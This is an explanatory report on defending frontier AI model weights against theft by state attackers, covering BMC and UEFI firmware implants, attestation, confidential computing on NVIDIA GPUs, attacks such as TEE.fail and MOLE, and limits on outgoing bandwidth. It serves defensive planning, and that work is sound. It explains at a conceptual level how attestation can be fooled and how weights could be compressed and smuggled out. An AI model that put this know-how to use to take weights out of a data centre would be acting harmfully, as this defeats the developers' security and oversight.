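An attacker with a manufacturer's private signing key can sign an implant, and the root of trust will accept it. In 2023, extortionists published data they had stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and motherboards. Binarly found that the data included private Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 MSI products. Boot Guard, a feature of Intel processors, checks the first part of the UEFI firmware against a key permanently fixed in the hardware, so MSI couldn't replace that key on machines it had already sold.

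Careless use of test keys has a similar effect, because many people may have a copy of the private key. Ivanov reports that the X13SEM-F used test keys for some of its startup checks. Supermicro replied that other code also checks the firmware with production keys. That may be so, but in CVE-2025-6198 one of the other checks failed.

Version numbers don't help against a stolen key, since the thief can sign an implant with any version number. Google keeps the key for Titan's firmware in an offline device that several people have to unlock together. A state could still try to recruit those people or break into the system that builds the firmware, but either would be much harder than buying a key from criminals. No state is publicly known to have used a stolen key to put an implant on a GPU server.

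#### Takeover after a clean boot

A root of trust checks firmware when a device starts, but a BMC may then run for months. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running BMC and keeps the malicious code in memory, the flash stays unchanged and the next signature check succeeds. NVIDIA's researchers ran code on a BMC in this way without logging in, and attackers have used CVE-2024-54085 to bypass the login on real-world BMCs.

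Such an attacker may be able to go further into a GPU server. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes a flaw in NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that may give someone with administrator rights on the BMC the same rights on the GPUs' management controller. Its severity score is 6.7, mainly because the attacker needs the BMC rights first. Exploiting the flaw does not require altering any firmware, and does not by itself give access to the weights.

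The attacker loses the foothold when the BMC restarts, unless the malicious code gets into storage that the root of trust doesn't check. Regular BMC restarts would make this kind of attack less useful, and on most servers they don't interrupt the host. An attacker with access to the management network could attack again, though each attempt would give the operator another chance to notice it.

### What attestation across a fleet would reveal

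The table assumes that an operator has working roots of trust on the BMC and UEFI of every server and compares their measurements with the manufacturer's published values. Its entries are inferences from how these checks work.

| Implant or attack | Blocked at startup? | Visible through attestation? |
|---|---|---|
| Implant in the UEFI flash, like MoonBounce | Yes | Yes |
| Implant in the BMC firmware, like iLOBleed | Yes | Yes, even if the BMC displays a false version number |
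| Altered BMC kernel behind a genuine bootloader, as on the Supermicro board | Not if the root of trust checks only the bootloader | Only if something also measures the kernel |
| Old, vulnerable firmware with a valid signature | Only if the device blocks downgrades | Yes, if the operator insists on the current version |
| Implant signed with a stolen key | No | Yes, because its hash matches no known release |
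| Malicious code in a BMC configuration backup, as Moore demonstrated | No | Probably not |
| Altered boot loader on the disk, like RayInitiator | Secure Boot should block it | Yes, if the operator also checks the TPM's measurements |
| Implant in a drive or power supply without attestation | Only if the part checks its own firmware | No |
| Code that exists only in memory | No | No |

Attestation would work particularly well against implants like those already publicly known, because most of them change stored firmware or boot software. It also helps when a signature check misses a malicious image. For example, an image signed with a stolen key passes the signature check but still has the wrong hash. Operators can compare hashes with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for its external roots of trust and the components they protect.

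A hardware root of trust would be poor at detecting an attack that uses CVE-2026-97631, because the attacker's code arrives after the UEFI flash has been checked. The flash measurement would be clean, and the later measured-boot record may be unreliable.

A verifier that requests measurements again an hour later usually gets the same ones, because they describe what the machine loaded at its last start. Repeated checks, or "continuous" attestation, can quickly catch a server that has just booted with the wrong firmware, but they don't inspect the memory of a server that booted correctly and was attacked afterwards. To detect that kind of attack, an operator needs other evidence, such as unexpected logins to the BMC or unusual traffic on the management network.

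The reference values can also be wrong. If an attacker gets malicious code into the system that builds the firmware, the manufacturer will sign the compromised firmware and publish its hash as the correct one. Google makes the same point about its own software, and says it has invested heavily in protecting its build process.

#### False alarms

A fleet of identical servers makes an implant easier to spot, since one altered server would differ from thousands of others. But operators still have to investigate the difference. Google says most of its attestation failures come from bugs in software updates, not attackers. Its systems first try to automatically reinstall any machine that fails attestation, and they halt an update if failures are rising.

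This is a sensible way to run a fleet, but it could lead staff to mistake an implant for a fault. If bad updates made 1% of the servers in a 2,000-server cluster fail a check each month (an illustrative figure), the operator would see 20 failures, and a single implant would make it 21. Reinstallation wouldn't remove an implant from the BMC or UEFI, so that server would probably fail again, and its flash would be worth copying before anyone repairs or scraps it. The server would get no work in the meantime, so the check would protect the weights even if nobody realised why the server had failed.

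### Whether operators of GPU clusters check continuously

The largest cloud providers say that they check their servers, but not how often they check GPU servers in particular.

Google attests machines at "defined points", including just before it schedules work on them. This means frequent checks for machines that run many short jobs, but a server that runs one model for weeks might go much longer between checks, depending on the other defined points. Microsoft says that its Host Attestation Service checks servers before they join the fleet, and has described Cerberus as enforcing firmware integrity from before boot through to run time. AWS verifies firmware at every boot or reset and controls writes to it afterwards, but its description of Nitro doesn't include a regular remote check of each server like Google's.

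These accounts come from the companies themselves, and Google's dates from May 2024. They are still fairly good evidence that basic checks exist, because all three providers have built special hardware for the checks.

Much less is public about companies that run their data centres on servers from NVIDIA, Supermicro or Dell. Even Google has had difficulty with off-the-shelf hardware because Titan's attestation depends on the company's own interfaces, as two of its engineers, Fenner and Andersen, explained in a conference talk. Common standards should make such hardware easier to attest. The Open Compute Project's industry specification, *Attestation of System Components* (2020), added support in 2023 for SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's roots of trust use to report their measurements.

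NVIDIA lets customers check their servers' firmware, but the operator has to log in to each BMC, collect the measurements and compare them. On the GB200 switch trays, the TPM's measurements aren't available through the BMC, so the operator has to fetch them over a separate connection. A cluster works normally without these checks, and no frontier AI company appears to have said publicly whether it does them. A company that rents its servers may not be able to do them, because providers often don't give customers access to the BMC. It would then have to take the provider's word or ask for the signed measurements.

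## Whether a compromised host can read weights on the GPU

On an ordinary GPU server, an attacker who controls the host's Linux kernel can almost always read the weights. With confidential computing on, the same attacker should get only encrypted data, because it is designed to protect data from a hostile host. Researchers have found weaknesses in confidential computing, but nobody appears to have published an attack that reads weights from a data-centre GPU through firmware alone. The protection depends on the operator withholding the decryption key until it has proof of what the server is running. No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it trains or serves its main models this way.

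### An ordinary server

The kernel manages all of the host's memory and controls which programs can use which devices. While the serving software loads a model, an attacker running code in the kernel can read the decrypted files, take the decryption key from the software's memory, or copy the buffers that hold weights on their way to the GPU.

An attacker who compromises the host after the weights are loaded can still access the GPU's memory. Part of each GPU appears to the host as a range of memory addresses, and according to Gu and colleagues, a host administrator can use these addresses to read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. The attacker could also use NVIDIA's driver to copy the data out in bulk. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a speed of 51.6 GB/s for ordinary copies from the host to one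 B200 GPU. If copies in the other direction are about as fast, copying that GPU's 183 GB of usable memory to the host would take about four seconds.

The weight files are probably the easier target, though. The serving software splits the weights across eight GPUs in its own layout, so an attacker who read them from GPU memory would have to work out how the pieces fit together. An attacker who had the files could use the software's own loading code to do that.

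The IOMMU doesn't stop this attacker, because the kernel sets the IOMMU's rules. Kernel lockdown makes it harder for an administrator to take over the kernel, but they can usually read the weights without doing so, for example by attaching a debugger to the serving program.

A UEFI or BMC implant therefore needs no GPU-specific code. If it can take over Linux, ordinary software can then read the weights on the GPU.

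### How confidential computing works on NVIDIA GPUs

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. It extends a feature of the host processor, Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and doesn't work without one. An operator who uses it to protect weights would go through roughly these steps:

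1. The host starts a protected virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor also records a measurement of the software it started with.
2. The GPU boots signed firmware, enters confidential mode and closes most of its address range to the host.
3. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, sets up an authenticated session with a processor inside the GPU. On an H100 the two sides derive 44 keys from one shared secret, for different kinds of traffic.
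4. The virtual machine requests an attestation report from the GPU. The GPU signs it with a key that it derives from a secret NVIDIA burned into the chip. A verifier compares the report's measurements with NVIDIA's published values and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificates.
5. The virtual machine sends the processor's and the GPU's reports to a key service that the owner of the weights runs on other machines. If both reports meet the owner's policy, the service sends the key that decrypts the weights.
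6. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a session key and puts them in a buffer outside its protected memory. The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them inside its own protected memory.

The host can read the buffer in step 6 but doesn't have the session key.

Step 5 is the owner's responsibility, and the other steps give little protection without it. If an implant starts the virtual machine with altered software or leaves confidential mode off, the reports will show this, the key service will withhold the key, and the attacker will have only an encrypted file. But if any machine on the network can fetch the key, or if the key is stored in the disk image, the attacker can start an ordinary virtual machine and decrypt the weights there.

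Gu and colleagues tested the access rules in step 2 by reading every register address in a 16 MB range on an H100. With confidential mode off, about 8% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 registers (0.02%) did. NVIDIA hasn't published what all of those registers do, so outsiders can't confirm that they are harmless.

#### Differences between Hopper and Blackwell

Large models need several GPUs, and this is where the two generations differ most.

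| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Link between host and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Eight GPUs in one protected virtual machine | Yes, in a mode called Protected PCIe | Yes |
| Links among the GPUs | Not encrypted in that mode | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Not encrypted | Sources disagree |

NVIDIA added Protected PCIe for eight-GPU Hopper servers after the single-GPU version, but Gu and colleagues report that it leaves traffic among the GPUs unencrypted for speed. An attacker who replaced the firmware on the NVSwitch chips that carry this traffic could therefore read it, though little of it is weights.

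*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of performance and cost, reports that Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory, and Asad and Grunseid say the same. Gu and colleagues mention only encrypted links among Blackwell's expected additions. The disagreement matters if an attacker physically taps the memory chips, but it matters little for a firmware attack, since the GPU still has to decrypt the data to use it.

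### Which components have to be trustworthy

The trusted computing base is every component that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. For confidential computing on an NVIDIA server, it looks like this:

| Component | In the trusted computing base? |
|---|---|
| Host UEFI | No |
| BMC | No |
| Host Linux and hypervisor | No |
| Network cards and drives | No |
| Host processor, with its microcode and security firmware | Yes |
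| Software inside the protected virtual machine, including NVIDIA's driver | Yes |
| GPU and its firmware | Yes |
| The owner's key service | Yes |

This design protects much better against firmware implants because the two best-documented places to put one, UEFI and the BMC, are both outside the trust boundary. Turning off a host's Secure Boot through the BMC, as NVIDIA's researchers did, would not by itself expose the weights.

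Judging by the public record, the host processor is the weakest of the trusted components. Gu and colleagues cite eight works on security flaws in AMD's version of the technology and four on flaws in Intel's. In some of the attacks on AMD's version, a malicious host chooses when to send interrupts to the virtual machine. A UEFI implant that controlled the host would be well placed to exploit such a flaw. Intel and AMD fix many of these flaws with updates, and a key service can refuse processors that lack them, but a state may know of flaws that the manufacturers don't.

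An attacker can get the unencrypted weights through software inside the virtual machine, either by stealing an engineer's login or by planting code in a library that the serving software uses. Attestation does not protect against a flaw in approved software.

#### What a BMC implant could still do

- It could shut the server down or keep restarting it. Confidential computing makes no promises about availability.
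- It could change the GPU's settings or try to install older firmware. Attestation should reveal this the next time the key service checks. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* adds that operators can't go back from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to version 1.7.1 or earlier, at least not with NVIDIA's support.
- It could help the attacker take over the host and watch when encrypted data moves, and how much of it.
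- It could wait. If somebody found a serious flaw in the processor or the GPU, an attacker already on thousands of hosts could use it before the operator had installed the fix.

The last of these is probably the most useful to a state. The state would install an implant in the hope of exploiting a future flaw, which might not turn up while the weights are still valuable.

### The GPU's firmware and its root of trust

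An attacker who controlled the GPU's firmware could defeat confidential computing directly, because that firmware manages the memory where the weights are plain.

An NVIDIA GPU checks this firmware in stages. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU's first security processor passes its own checks, then verifies a small firmware image for the main control processor. That image verifies the much larger one that runs the GPU from then on.

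The GPU also mixes measurements of its firmware into the key that signs attestation reports. A GPU that started with different firmware would derive a different key, so the altered firmware couldn't use the original key to sign a report containing the old measurements.

To get past these protections, an attacker would need NVIDIA's signing key, a flaw in one of the checks, or a flaw in genuine firmware that lets the attacker take it over while it runs. The third may be the most realistic, because the control processor accepts many types of command. Gu and colleagues extracted the codes for 1,588 types from NVIDIA's development software. In confidential mode, the host can't forge the encrypted contents of a command, so it has much less to attack. A takeover of running firmware wouldn't show up in the attestation report, just as an attack on a BMC after a clean boot wouldn't.

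On a server without confidential computing, an attacker who controls Linux can already get the weights, so a state would have little reason to use a firmware implant unless it wanted a foothold that would survive a clean-up of everything else.

### What the security study of NVIDIA's design found

Gu and colleagues' study, which first appeared in 2025, is the most detailed public examination of this system. They identified six paths data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU, and examined what a hostile host could see or change on each.

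| Path | What the host could see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Unencrypted headers. By changing them, the host might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Small memory transfers through that processor | Timing that hints at the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory errors | A pointer that shows when an error has occurred |
| Memory shared between host and GPU programs | Some unprotected queue data, though the GPU checks signatures on the commands themselves |
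| Erasing memory after use | The erase commands, and completion signals that the host could alter |
| CUDA, the software that runs AI programs | Unknown, because the code is closed |

None of these let the researchers read weights. They reported all of them to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and hiding the timing differences.

The last entry is the most important because weights travel by the CUDA path. The researchers could see CUDA fetch its encryption keys but couldn't follow what it did with each piece of data. In another test, Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the host and measured 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption software. This is good evidence that CUDA encrypts bulk copies in that direction, and it probably encrypts copies to the GPU as well.

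The study applies directly to data-centre GPUs, since the researchers worked on an H100. It provides little evidence about Blackwell, or about eight GPUs working together, because they tested one GPU at a time. The memory-erasure feature seems to have been unfinished when they studied it. NVIDIA's newer drivers create a key for encrypting the erase commands but don't yet use it.

### MOLE and FAARM

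*MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an attack on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and don't check their firmware. Like NVIDIA's GPUs, they contain a small processor that schedules work, and the host's driver loads that processor's firmware.

Researchers had earlier designed several protected environments for these GPUs, including StrongBox and CAGE. Broadly, the host handles only encrypted data, and hardware blocks its access to the GPU's memory before the data is decrypted there. Lu and colleagues replaced the small processor's firmware, and nothing verified the new version. Once the data was decrypted, the malicious firmware read the protected memory directly. Hasan (2025), in *FAARM*, reports that the attack stole data at more than 40 MB/s and that the attacker could also alter an AI model's answers.

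The designers of these environments wanted to keep the trusted software small, at about 5,000 lines of code, and treated the scheduling processor as just part of the GPU. The firmware-related code is about 60,000 lines, so verifying it inside the protected environment would have made the environment many times larger.

Hasan proposes a defence called FAARM, in which the most privileged software on the Arm chip would check the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, reject older versions and lock the firmware's memory to prevent changes after the check. In Hasan's prototype, the check took 1.34 milliseconds on average. But the prototype emulated these steps in software on Google's Colab service, so it is evidence that the logic works and the check is fast, not that FAARM would withstand an attack on a real Mali chip.

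MOLE doesn't work on the data-centre GPUs that hold frontier weights. Hasan writes that the problem also affects cloud accelerators, but Lu and colleagues demonstrated it only on Mali GPUs. They point out that NVIDIA has a processor for verifying firmware and that AMD doesn't allow modified firmware. NVIDIA's GPUs already have most of what FAARM would add. MOLE still confirms that blocking the host's access to GPU memory isn't enough by itself. If someone bypassed NVIDIA's signature checks, the rest of the attack could work much as it does on Mali.

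### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack, disclosed in October 2025, that breaks the host processor's half of confidential computing.

The researchers built a device that sits between a server's DDR5 memory and its main board and records the data passing between them. It cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The recorded data was encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. The team matched encrypted values to the steps of a signing operation and used them to recover the secret key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate attestation reports.

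With that key, they could sign false reports for software that had no protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them run GPU workloads unprotected while every check succeeded.

The attack applies to data-centre GPU servers, although it doesn't break the GPU's own security. Intel (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors as affected, along with the Xeon 6, which Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU test server used. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Intel and AMD both say the technology isn't meant to stop physical attacks, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. According to the researchers, Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption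 on existing processors with an update.

A firmware implant can't carry out this attack, because somebody has to install the device and also control the host's operating system. But guarding the data centre may not be enough, because the attacker doesn't necessarily need to touch the target's servers. A state could buy a Xeon server, extract its key in a laboratory, and then use false reports to request the weights' decryption key from anywhere that can reach the key service. A firmware implant inside the cluster might supply that network access and the encrypted files.

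This would work only if the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing the processors known to be in secure locations and refusing all others, much as Google's attestation policy does. A company that knows which servers it uses could do this easily, and a state would then need physical access to one of the listed servers.

### Ascend-CC

TEE.fail and the flaws in AMD's and Intel's technology all threaten NVIDIA's design because it trusts the host processor. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that does not trust the host. The researchers, at Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator.

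The owner of the model encrypts the weights in a secure place and agrees on a key with the accelerator itself. The host copies the encrypted weights into the accelerator's memory but never has the key. When the host tells the accelerator to run the model, the accelerator does the following:

1. It removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model and the input.
2. It checks that the programs and their order match what the owner approved.
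3. It decrypts the weights and the input, and runs the model.
4. It encrypts the answer and gives the host access to that part of memory only.

The order of the first three steps matters because a host that still had access when decryption began could copy the weights. The second step stops a subtler attack, in which a hostile host adds an instruction that copies some of the weights into the answer. This would leak weights even if every other protection worked as designed.

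Dhar and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.91% with a very small language model and 0.028% with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. These figures are encouraging, but the models are far smaller than frontier ones. Dhar and colleagues say that one 910A, which has 32 GB of memory, can't hold a 70-billion-parameter model. Frontier models need many accelerators that constantly exchange data. That case is harder, and it is where NVIDIA's design loses most of its speed.

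Ascend-CC's security still depends on the accelerator's firmware, including a small version of Linux that runs on the chip. The chip accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The design does not try to prevent side-channel attacks. The prototype ran on a data-centre accelerator, but Ascend-CC is a research system. Thiergart and colleagues cite it as a promising approach for SL5.

### Three implants compared

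The table below applies this to a server where a state has placed a working implant in one part and the owner releases the key to the weights only after attestation. The entries are inferences from the designs.

| Implant in | No confidential computing | NVIDIA's confidential computing | Accelerator that excludes the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| UEFI | Takes over Linux and reads the weights | Gets encrypted data, unless the attacker also has a flaw in the host processor's protection | Gets encrypted data, and a flaw in the host processor doesn't help |
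| BMC | Takes over the host, probably at a restart, and then reads the weights | Same as UEFI. It can also change GPU settings, which attestation should reveal | Same as UEFI |
| GPU or accelerator firmware | Reads the weights in the accelerator's memory | Reads the weights if the firmware passes the signature check and attestation | Same as with NVIDIA's design |

The first two rows improve a lot from left to right, but the last hardly improves. Both designs give a state more reason to attack the accelerator's firmware, which is much harder to alter than a typical BMC's but much harder for outsiders to inspect. An implant there would still have to send the weights out, probably through the host or a network card.

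### What is public about its use and cost

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* markets a product called Confidential Bare Metal to "frontier model builders" as a way to run models in other companies' data centres, and says confidential computing is in its third generation with the new Rubin GPUs. This suggests NVIDIA sees demand, but it is weak evidence that any particular developer has adopted the technology. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered H100s with confidential computing ready for production use, and that no cloud provider offered it on the B100, a Blackwell GPU. A company might also use confidential computing without saying so.

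Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, published the most detailed measurements of the protection's overhead. They ran the same work on one server with eight B200s, with the protection on and off.

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, with short answers | About 14% |
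| Inference on one GPU, with standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives a similar best-case figure, 98% of unprotected performance. Both companies have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but Asad and Grunseid also published and explained their worse results.

The slowdown has two main causes. First, encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the host gives the GPU a piece of work, and ordinary software does this well over a hundred times for each step of generating text. Engineers can remove most of this delay by bundling the work. Second, encrypting traffic among GPUs slows that traffic by 10–18%, and software can't fix this. Training involves more of this traffic than inference, so it slows down more. Training with 8-bit numbers, which many developers use to save time, took 24% longer.

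Loading a model is also slower. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted copies at 3.5 to 10 GB/s per GPU. At those speeds, loading a 2 TB model onto eight GPUs would take roughly 25 to 70 seconds instead of about five, if storage could keep up. The delay hardly matters for a server that then runs the model for weeks.

Cost is therefore no longer a strong reason to leave inference unprotected. At a 3% slowdown, a company serving a model on 10,000 GPUs would lose the equivalent of about 300. It would also need engineers to tune the software without detailed GPU profiling, which NVIDIA disables in confidential mode to prevent leaks.

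With current software, confidential mode would probably slow a frontier training run by well over 13%. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10–13% slowdown when training models of about 40 billion parameters on a single server, but a frontier run uses thousands of GPUs in many servers. On their system, confidential mode also blocked the direct connection between a GPU and a network card, so data for another server would have to go through host memory and the slow encrypted link. They didn't measure how much this slows training. Inference has the same problem when a model is too large for one server.

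The planned solution is hardware that encrypts the link itself and lets trusted devices reach the virtual machine's memory directly. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained the first parts of the necessary support in February 2026. In June, Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI hosting, was still waiting for the rest.

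## How the size of the weights limits theft

An attacker who can read weights inside a data centre still has to transfer them to a machine the attacker controls, and the weights are very large for stolen data. Copying the memory of one B200 GPU to its host might take about four seconds, but sending a whole model out of the building could take anywhere from hours to years, depending on how fast data can leave.

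### Transfer times

If the weights take up S bytes and the attacker can send B bits per second, the transfer takes t = 8S/B seconds, because each byte has eight bits. For 1 TB at 1 gigabit per second, that is 8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Rate | 1 TB | 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
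| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 93 days |

The largest models may well exceed 1 TB. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". A 3 TB file would take three times as long to transfer as the 1 TB file in the table's middle column.

The right-hand column is included because a thief may be able to compress the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report shrinking a small open model about 16-fold with little loss of performance. That model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is modest evidence about frontier models, and weights that a company already stores compactly would shrink less. Still, an operator who plans around the full file size is probably too optimistic, and a tenth of that size seems a safer assumption.

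A slow transfer helps the defender mainly by allowing more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, so a transfer that lasts T days finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. At 1% a day, a 9.3-day transfer would succeed about 91% of the time, a 93-day transfer about 39% of the time, and a 2.5-year transfer about once in 11,000 attempts. At 0.1% a day, even the 2.5-year transfer would succeed about 40% of the time. These percentages are only illustrations, since the real daily chance isn't fixed and a fast transfer probably stands out more than a slow one. They do suggest that a low transfer rate helps the defender much less when monitoring is weak.

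Transfer time also affects how much a state gains from a firmware implant. If the transfer takes 2.2 hours, the attacker can finish before the server next restarts, so the implant's ability to survive a restart hardly matters. If it takes 2.5 years, the operator will restart, reinstall and update the server many times. An implant that survives these changes would keep the attacker's access, but the operator may scrap the server before the transfer finishes, and the stolen model may be well behind newer ones by then.

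### How many servers the attacker has to reach

NVIDIA's H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has about 1.1 TB. A 1 TB model fits, but leaves only roughly 0.13 TB for inference (answering users' requests). An operator might prefer to spread the model over two servers or use a DGX B300, which has twice the memory. A copy of the model used for inference therefore sits on one server or a few.

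One working implant could therefore be enough to reach a complete set of weights. A company with a popular model also runs many copies of it. If 2,000 servers each held half of a model, there would be 1,000 complete copies, and the defender would have to protect all of them because the attacker needs only one.

Training spreads the model over many more servers. A training run must also store other data, such as the optimiser's records of recent changes, and this data usually takes up several times as much memory as the weights. Developers also use thousands of servers to finish in a reasonable time. If they split a 1 TB model evenly over 1,000 servers, each would hold 1 GB of weights, and an attacker who could read only the share on each infected server would need implants in nearly all of them.

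That is close to the worst case for the attacker. Large training runs often keep several complete copies of the model, each on a smaller group of servers, so dozens or hundreds of implants might be enough. In some arrangements, each server also briefly receives the other servers' shares, so the attacker would need far fewer. Spreading a training run across servers is a real obstacle to theft, but it is a side effect of how engineers divide the work, and they may change it for reasons unrelated to security.

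Needing more implants also raises the risk of discovery. Suppose each implant independently has a 1% chance of being found during the theft. Two implants would both stay hidden 98% of the time, a hundred would all stay hidden 37% of the time, and a thousand would almost never all stay hidden. In practice the chances are not independent, because a defender who finds one implant will look for the same thing on every other server. But the thousandth implant may be little harder to install than the first, because the servers are nearly identical and the same management software reaches them all.

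An attacker may be able to avoid the problem by stealing the weights from storage. Training software regularly saves the whole model there so that a crash doesn't ruin the run. These saved copies, called checkpoints, contain all the weights in one place, as do the files from which inference servers load a finished model.

### Stealing a decryption key

A careful operator encrypts those files, so the attacker also needs the key. A typical key is 256 bits, which would take less than 3 milliseconds to send even at 100 kilobits per second, so no usable limit on outgoing traffic could prevent its theft.

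The key is worthless without the encrypted file, which is about as large as the weights themselves. What changes is where the attacker can get the file, and how many machines they have to compromise:

- One implant on a machine that receives the key may be enough, even if thousands of servers share the training run.
- The encrypted file can come from any place that holds a copy under the same key, such as a backup, another data centre or a discarded drive.

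B in the formula is then the rate at the least protected of these places. If the GPU cluster can send only 100 kilobits per second but a backup site can send 1 gigabit per second, an attacker with the key can copy the weights from the backup site in 2.2 hours, rather than from the cluster in 2.5 years. An attacker who already has the encrypted file needs to send only the key.

Frontier models can have many such places. According to Anthropic's February report, customers could use its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from the company. Anthropic says it has technical controls that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. This should limit stray copies, but the perimeter has to include every cloud that serves the model.

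Operators can also make a stolen key less useful by encrypting each site's copy of the weights with a different key, so that a key from one cluster won't decrypt a backup elsewhere. Changing a key later doesn't help against someone who already has both the old key and a copy encrypted with it.

A stronger measure is to keep the keys for encrypted data out of the host's reach. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a dedicated secure element in each accelerator to hold them. Products that tie weights to particular hardware are at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such scheme, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. The scheme's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

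### Limits on outgoing traffic

Encrypting the files doesn't protect the weights once they are in GPU memory, but an operator can limit how much data leaves the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, states that if only 10 GB leaves, no thief can have taken more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. Such a limit is unusually useful against firmware implants because the operator doesn't have to find the implant or know how it got there.

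#### Anthropic's egress controls

The best-known example in use is at Anthropic, which announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). These controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold weights. The company described most of its new security measures as established good practice, but called this one more experimental.

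The controls slow a thief down and raise an alarm. Security systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed, even after compromising much else. To set the limits, staff had to find out what data was leaving and why, which the company said also improved their ability to detect intrusions. Anthropic thought it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and saw the controls as a step towards that.

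It is hard to tell how far Anthropic has got. Its later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview says only that the controls make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the limits. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that bandwidth limits were still among the ten controls in that month's report. The public version of the report withholds caveats on six of the ten and doesn't identify which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have important exceptions.

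Anthropic designed these protections against criminals and other non-state attackers, and says that states able to use novel chains of unknown flaws are out of scope. The controls would still slow a state that had got inside, but they are weak evidence that any company could currently stop it from getting the weights out.

#### The physical limit in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft goes further and puts every system that needs direct access to the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of a network that is itself cut off from the internet. Hardware then limits how fast data can leave the enclave. The draft treats this limit as the last line of defence, which should hold even if monitoring misses the theft.

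The limit on the data rate has to be in hardware because a state that has broken into the network may be able to change a limit set in software. A setting in an ordinary switch might not be enough, since network cards and switches run firmware too. An attacker cannot reconfigure a link to exceed the rate it can physically carry.

Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a rate, but the formula can be used to estimate one. Suppose an operator wants the theft of a 1 TB model to take at least a year, even if the thief needs to send only a tenth of it. The limit would be about 25 kilobits per second, which allows around 270 MB a day, or about 45 million English words at six bytes each. That would probably be enough for a few hundred researchers, but it might not be enough for thousands of AI agents that constantly send code and logs out of the enclave.

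The draft suggests ways to send less data out of the enclave. Operators could remove a model's reasoning from its answers, or send summaries of results instead of raw data. The strongest models could also write high-level plans for experiments that weaker models outside would carry out.

Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and operators may not connect two enclaves directly over a network. They would have to use encrypted physical media to move anything that exceeds the limit. This would seriously hamper a developer who trains one model across several sites, because those sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. Such training may be infeasible, according to the draft. Its one alternative, which is speculative, is for sites doing reinforcement learning to synchronise once a day by physically carrying drives between them.

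### When a limit works

#### Outputs much smaller than the weights

A limit on outgoing traffic can't be lower than what the company needs to send. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and say that operators will need other controls where this is false.

The assumption seems reasonable for a company's internal research but can fail for a popular chatbot. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text-only service receives ten pages a day, at 500 words a page. At six bytes per word, 100 million users would receive about 3 TB a day. If ten data centres shared this load equally, each would have to send 1 TB every 3.3 days. Images, voice or video would add to this, and they need far more bandwidth than text. A limit just above the text-only rate would prevent someone from stealing the weights in two hours,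 but not in a week.

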